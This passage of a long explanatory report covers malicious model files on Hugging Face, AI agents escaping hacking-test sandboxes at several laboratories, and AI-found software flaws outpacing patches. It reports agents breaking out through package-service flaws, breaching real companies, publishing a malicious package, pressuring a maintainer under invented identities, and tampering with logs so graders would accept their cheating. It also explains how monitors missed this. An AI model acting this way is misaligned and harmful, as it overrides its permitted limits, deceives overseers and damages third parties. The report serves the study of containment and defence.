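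Some publishers still use pickle because their models contain more than weights. A YOLO file stores parts of the model's structure as Python objects, which safetensors cannot hold. For such users, Kellas and colleagues built a loader with a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and opened 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, but it failed on 36 of 51 YOLO models. Large organisations also use pickle. The files Qin and colleagues found included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

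### Attacks outside the weights

Storing weights in a safe file format does not protect a user who runs other code from the same repository. In May 2026 somebody published a fake OpenAI model with a description copied from the real one and told users to start it with a script, which installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake topped Hugging Face's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the download count.

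Some models also come with their own Python code, which Transformers runs only if the user allows it. In November 2026 JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that used this feature to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent first compromised the machine it ran on. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of other victims.

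Attackers have also used GGUF, a format from 2023 for running language models on personal computers. Like safetensors, it holds data rather than a program, but it also includes a chat template, a pattern that the software applies to every prompt before passing it to the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program in the file after the model's weights. The program lets the attacker control the victim's computer. The attacker later changed the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program.

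Opening the file did nothing by itself; the attack worked only if someone ran the command. The "victims" in the title are therefore downloads. Another campaign targeted coding agents, which run commands themselves. GGUF software could refuse files with extra data at the end, as safetensors has done since its audit, but an attacker could still use the template to make the model recommend a command that downloads the program from elsewhere.

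## Test environments at the AI laboratories

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well those models could hack. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. No outside attacker took part, and some of the models were not yet available to ordinary users. The security lag here is the time between when a laboratory starts testing a model and when its test environment can contain that model.

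### Why laboratories test hacking, and how to do it safely

Before releasing a model, a laboratory needs to know how well the model can break into computers, so that it can choose suitable safeguards. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a target machine and ask the model to get it by any means it can find. They switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests in the public product, because otherwise a low score might show only that the classifiers worked. The model therefore attacks with few of its normal restraints. The tests reward persistence, and evaluators run them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually appear.

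Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company expects of anyone who runs such tests on its unreleased models. The sandbox should have no internet access and should connect only to the service that runs the model. Evaluators should verify this before every test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. A monitor should follow the run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. The prompt should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. Anthropic wrote the list in August 2026, after tests that broke most of these rules.

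### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach one internal service, a copy of the package manager Artifactory, which fetched packages. In its first public statement, OpenAI called this environment "highly isolated". It had assumed the service would pass on only packages. But the service had flaws that nobody knew about, and agents used them to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another there, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone.

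The warnings began two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through the package service, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

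The agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face might host them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages above 70,000. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used a stranger's account at another service to store files. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

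Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. Its staff had tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed this on 21 July, eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet without permission.

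The delay was longer because OpenAI did not run the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on these tests. It already ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents.

The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in. Most of the agents had already got their flags by cheating, but they expected the grading program to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Some agents read the messages, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left.

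### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Within a day it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the runs as they happened. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

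Each of the three incidents involved a different model. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package repository. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

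The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic missed it for about three months. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

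Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. The company also regrets leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible.

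Meta confirmed on 5 August that a model had hacked another company. Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CNN reporting quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026) reported that Irregular called it the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed, so one contractor's mistake had affected at least two laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and had promised a full account. In a letter to Meta dated 7 August, the office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Google's case became public in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini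 models had hacked three companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the activity had started three days earlier.

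| Tests | Internet connection | Incidents began | Noticed by the tester | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July break-ins | Closed, except through a package service with unknown flaws | 9 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Open by mistake | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Open by mistake | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
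| AISI | Open on purpose | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |

### Wrong settings and weak walls

Anthropic and Meta both used misconfigured test environments. An old and easy remedy is to run a program inside the sandbox before the test to check whether it can reach the internet. Anthropic wrote in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration, which nobody had verified.

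That check would not have helped OpenAI, whose models were able to break out of their environment. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and its direct connection to the internet was closed. The remaining route depended on flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about. After OpenAI blocked the first flaws in July, the agents soon found another. Since no test can prove that software has no unknown flaws, the laboratory has to reduce the number of services a sandbox can reach and assume that a model may still get out. A sandbox that contained last year's model may fail to contain this year's, so security can fall behind again with every new model.

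The division is less clear in practice. OpenAI made ordinary mistakes too. Many of its workloads shared one credential for the package service, and on 19 July agents took control of a machine through a Linux flaw that was already public. Anthropic believes a correct setting would have been enough in its own case, but this is not certain. In later simulations of coding work, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

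Both kinds of environment also contained tasks that the agents could not finish as intended. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, the internal research model could not reach its own, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a security measure as well as good test design.

### New rules and pauses

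The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August for organisations that build or run AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs, run riskier agents in strong sandboxes, refuse network connections by default and give each agent its own limited, short-lived credentials. They should not rely only on safeguards built into the model. A named person should be responsible for the agent, and staff should be able to "pull the plug" immediately, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes the advice.

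Refusing connections by default would have prevented the incidents at Irregular if someone had checked the setting. OpenAI's sandboxes already refused connections by default, so the more relevant advice for its case is to limit credentials, monitor in real time and be ready to halt. The advice is voluntary, and formal guidance will replace it.

By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the model mainly responsible for the break-in. On 18 August it announced tighter sandboxes, tighter network access and a pause in its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol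 use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Despite those controls, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A faster shutdown would have made little difference to the delays in June and July. In June the staff on call knew about the agents' message board and did not order a halt, and in July OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet.

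Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, and resumed both once it had new protections. A classifier now watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

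### Evidence that the measures work

Most of the published evidence comes from running new monitors on old incidents. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitor with the incident in mind and Anthropic built its blockers in response to the summer's events, so neither result shows how well the monitors would work against a different kind of escape.

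Anthropic's tests of safeguards that it had not built for escapes are more informative because some of the safeguards failed. Auto mode, the optional protection that did so well against planted instructions in web pages, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, because that run looked too much like a normal hacking exercise. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can therefore repeat its mistakes, and OpenAI relies heavily on such monitors.

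Newer models also behaved better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Outside investigators have mostly examined what went wrong, which is easier to check than whether the new barriers hold. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. OpenAI set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. It could also redact their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They found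 that the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the grading program would accept their cheating.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the company's account with what the model did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked for more, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

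An evaluator with access to a laboratory's systems could check some of the new measures directly. Running a program inside a sandbox would show whether the internet connection is closed, and ordering an unannounced halt would test the 35-second figure. Unknown flaws are much harder to check for, because an evaluator can only have a capable model look for them and see whether it gets out. OpenAI's models already do this continually, and the most useful figures the company could publish are how often they succeed and how long its staff take to notice.

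## Software flaws found by AI faster than they are fixed

The skill that let AI models break out of their test environments also lets them find flaws in ordinary software, such as web browsers, operating systems and the free libraries that other programs use. Security teams began using models for this on a large scale in 2026, and they now find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them. Many of these flaws are old mistakes that nobody had noticed. The lag in this case is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the day users have the repair.

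### The steps from discovery to repair

Someone first finds the flaw by reading the code or feeding the program strange inputs until it crashes. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers if the software is open source. The maintainers reproduce the flaw to confirm it and judge how serious it is. They write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Each user then has to install the new version, and until they do, attackers can still use the flaw on that user's computer.

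People who find a flaw normally keep it secret while the maintainers fix it. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Anthropic publishes the details after 90 days, or 45 days after a patch, with some exceptions. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. Its release starts a race between attackers and the users who have not yet installed it. A flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know about it is called a zero-day.

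AI has sped up finding flaws more than confirming or patching them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for Firefox 150 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Confirming and patching still depend on people, although models help with both. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in published flaws often just means that people were ill or on holiday.

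### The 2026 record

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, more than double its 48,150 for all of 2025, with more than six weeks of the year left. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, had raised its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had ever fixed in a full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

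Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the new entries. This is an informed judgment, because finders don't have to name their tools. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI. Some of the growth also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws to the catalogue.

Attackers have used about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws. If the share also holds for the flaws published since the summer, the number exploited would be about 1,400. VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), though that number includes flaws from earlier years. Attackers will also start using some of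 this autumn's flaws later.

Because attackers exploit so few flaws, it makes little sense for companies to prioritize patches by severity score alone. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises them to also consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much the business depends on that system. In June, FIRST expected the workload to roughly double for people who maintain software but stay steady for those who install patches, provided the latter could pick out the flaws that matter.

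### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

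Outsiders can't see most of the repairs the partners make to their own products. They can see more of Anthropic's search of open-source software because Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard. In the spring figures below, the count of flaws found comes from Help Net Security, the count of reports from VulnCheck, and the count of patches from The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

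| | Spring 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 (May) | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (June) | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (May) | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from about 6% in spring to 12% in autumn, if the two figures use the same definitions. But the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

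On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much harsher assessment. Patrick Garrity found that only 217 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 193 that it had not yet reported.

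KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Garrity's 217 is so much lower than Anthropic's 629. Anthropic's number includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity's includes only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's number is the better measure of repair, since a patch protects users even if nobody updates the ledger. Anthropic had also added 4,613 of the entries since 8 September, which left many maintainers less than two months to fix them.

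The dispute over accuracy is harder to settle. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings were real flaws, but that rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security companies had checked, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers will never fix in the rate. Nearly two-thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, went to maintainers without that independent check. Some maintainers had asked for everything at once, and since October they have been able to request a scan and check the results themselves.

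The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that unchecked reports are much less accurate. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. One project can't give a general rate, and curl's code may have fewer serious flaws left than most. Still, each wrong report takes up a maintainer's time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. Claude also seems to exaggerate severity. In an evaluation that VulnCheck cites, it rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

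Garrity also found that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first. Attackers can find the same flaws, so a long queue of secret reports is itself a risk.

Anthropic agrees that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. It calls human review "the rate limiting step" and acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. In the spring, some maintainers asked it to slow down. To help them, Anthropic supports an Open Source Security Foundation project that processes reports, and in August it committed $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

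### How fast attackers and defenders move

The median time from a CVE's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck data in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The median covers only flaws that attackers used. For about 23% of these, down from 29% in 2025, attacks began on or before the day of publication, so even immediate patching would have been too late. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, a number that held steady while the catalogue grew quickly. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws and were no more likely to target these than others.

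Google's threat researchers saw faster growth, from 10.5 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, so most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Google suggested that AI tools may be helping attackers study patches and published demonstrations. In one case, an AI system found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

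Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google said this was largely because researchers point AI agents at important software, so the difference doesn't show that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber policy at the White House, writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that the gap between disclosure and first attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. He does not define the measure. Three hours can't be the typical time if VulnCheck's median is right, but it may describe the fastest cases.

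Healey also reports that organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw. Given VulnCheck's median, attackers would use a typical exploited flaw about five months before the average organisation patches it. This comparison is rough because a careful company patches the most dangerous flaws first.

Maintainers seem to fix flaws much faster than the organisations that use their software. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the average probably left out the slow cases. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Users would learn of these flaws sooner, but maintainers would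 have less time to prepare a patch.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Finding a flaw in one program is only part of breaking into an organisation. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, AISI puts them in a cyber range, a simulated company network. Its earlier range, *The Last Ones*, had 32 steps and weak defences. AISI reports that in spring 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

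AISI then spent five months building a harder range, *Zero Energy*, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious programs. Unlike its predecessor, it has no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra started with a computer on the network but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator.

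In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs of AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

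The models had several advantages over a real attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A Windows protection for login details was off for technical reasons. The most important advantage was a setup error in a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

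The result therefore shows what a model can do once it is inside, but it is weak evidence of how often a model could get in. The danger is still realistic, because real attackers often start with a stolen employee password, which the models didn't have. The setup error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same help. AISI called the results a minimum because a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

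The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh advised organisations to patch within hours rather than days, and to take offline any systems they can't patch or monitor.

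For now, the companies that make such models can refuse requests and watch for misuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without those controls, trail the best models by four to six months, so Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI has measured a gap of four to seven months, but cautions that it may not hold for the most recent advances.

### What could help defenders

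The owner of a system can search it for flaws before attackers do, and can fix them without having to persuade an outsider to act. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. AISI used models to examine its own research platform, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data through five separate weaknesses. AISI says the search cost less than £150, and its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. Two British government pilots have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in official systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

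Automatic patching could speed up the slower steps. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In summer 2024 one entry found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, according to Chris Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). Meserole, who heads an industry body for AI developers, argues that models can increasingly choose which flaws to fix first, write patches and test them. But a competition doesn't require volunteers to accept a patch or companies to install it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the think tank CSIS, found that the strongest results for AI-run defence still come from controlled tests and pilots.

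A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Testing can't do this, because a program that reads a one-megabyte file has more than 10^1,000,000 possible inputs. A proof covers all of them by reasoning from the code, and a small program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But proofs have taken a lot of labour. Specialists spent about 20 person-years on those for seL4, the core of an operating system.

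In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after repairing flaws in some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a proof for a RISC-V chip library, which shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

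This is a large advance, but each proof guarantees only the property it states. A library free of memory errors can still show one customer's records to another if its access rules are wrong. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* that proofs need precise descriptions of what software should do, and that there is no well-established way to write them even for C, the programming language on which much of the world's software is based. They recommend that developers start with partial descriptions that a computer can test against the code, and attempt proofs later. A proof also protects only users who have installed the proven version.

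### A return to the worm era?

Healey expects the near future to resemble the years around 2000, when worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, repeatedly disrupted the internet. In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes. Healey was then on the security team of an investment bank, which disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched its computers. The bank's ample defences didn't help, because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Healey cites an estimate that such worms cost more than $250 billion in today's money between 1999 and 2004.

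Healey distinguishes attacks that rely on common flaws from attacks that rely on deception. A spy who hides in a network for months needs patience and skill, and AI may not make that much easier. An attacker who uses a common flaw can hit thousands of targets and doesn't care which. Healey says these attacks became less dominant after Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 employees in security, and as companies built better defences. With AI finding tens of thousands of new flaws, Healey expects them to dominate again.

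The argument that AI will favor defenders is that old software contains a limited number of flaws. If defenders use AI to find and repair these, and search new code before releasing it, attackers with the same models will find little. Healey accepts that this could happen eventually, and borrows the image of a forest fire that clears old software so something better can grow. CSIS is more optimistic, provided governments and companies act quickly, but it also expects a dangerous transition. They therefore disagree mainly about how long the transition will last and who will be protected during it.

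Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod doubt that the number of flaws will fall. They expect cheap AI coding to produce ever larger programs with ever more mistakes, and they think automated flaw discovery helps attackers at least as much as defenders. In Endor Labs' test of Claude Fable 5, the model's code often worked but seldom fixed the vulnerability, which supports their first point.

Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't let its own agent crash its computers while installing a patch. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He suggests automating the least risky actions first, such as advising a person, while researchers look for ways to prove that other actions are safe.

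The record so far favours defenders, since exploitation of flaws has grown much less than discovery. Despite his criticism of Glasswing, Garrity thinks the current evidence shows that AI is more likely to help defenders than attackers. But that evidence comes from a period when the companies with the strongest models controlled who could use them. A much better test of Healey's prediction will be whether the share of exploited flaws stays low after models as capable as Astra become free to download.

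Even then, Healey expects the benefits to go mainly to the richest and best-run organisations and to customers of the big AI companies. Home routers, hospital equipment and industrial machinery mostly fall outside that protection. Attackers already target devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access equipment, which accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws Google counted in 2026. Haigh's advice to disconnect what can't be patched is sound for an old office server but much harder to follow for a hospital scanner that has to send images to a doctor.

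## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the eight cases involve several weaknesses, so each row below dates only the main one. "Unknown" means that published accounts don't give the date.

| Case and weakness | Release | First public warning | First working attack | Default fix | Criminal use | Who could fix it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: theft by email | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023 | Early 2024 with a click, Jan 2025 without | May 2025 for EchoLeak | None reported | Microsoft | New routes for stolen data |
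| Browser agents: planted text | Jul 2025 | Feb 2023 | Jul 2025 | Nov 2025 for Claude for Chrome, unknown for others | Malicious pages, no confirmed theft | Each browser's maker | Strongest safeguard is optional |
| MCP: tool poisoning | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 | Apr 2025 | None | None confirmed; postmark-mcp stole mail by other means | Protocol maintainers and makers of every host | Most hosts don't check descriptions |
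| Coding assistants: planted instructions | 2024 | Feb 2023 | Apr 2025 or earlier | Aug 2025 for one GitHub Copilot flaw | Nx malware used assistants, Aug 2025 | Makers of assistants and models | Insecure code, abandoned packages |
| OpenClaw: malicious skills | Nov 2025 | Sep 2025 or earlier | Jan 2026 or earlier | Partial, from Mar 2026 | Yes, by Jan 2026 | Maintainers, then each user | Sandbox off by default |
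| Model files: hidden code | Jan 2017 | Mar 2008 or earlier | Mar 2021 or earlier | Jan 2025 | Malicious uploads, victims unknown | Hugging Face and PyTorch | Models that still need pickle |
| Laboratory tests: models getting out | Unknown | Unknown | Jan 2026 | New controls since Aug 2026, unproven | No outside attacker | Each laboratory and its contractors | Unknown flaws in sandboxes |
| Flaws found by AI | 2026, at scale | Unknown | Unknown | None for most | 14 of 1,061 by mid-2026 | Maintainers, then each user | About 4,460 reported flaws without a patch |

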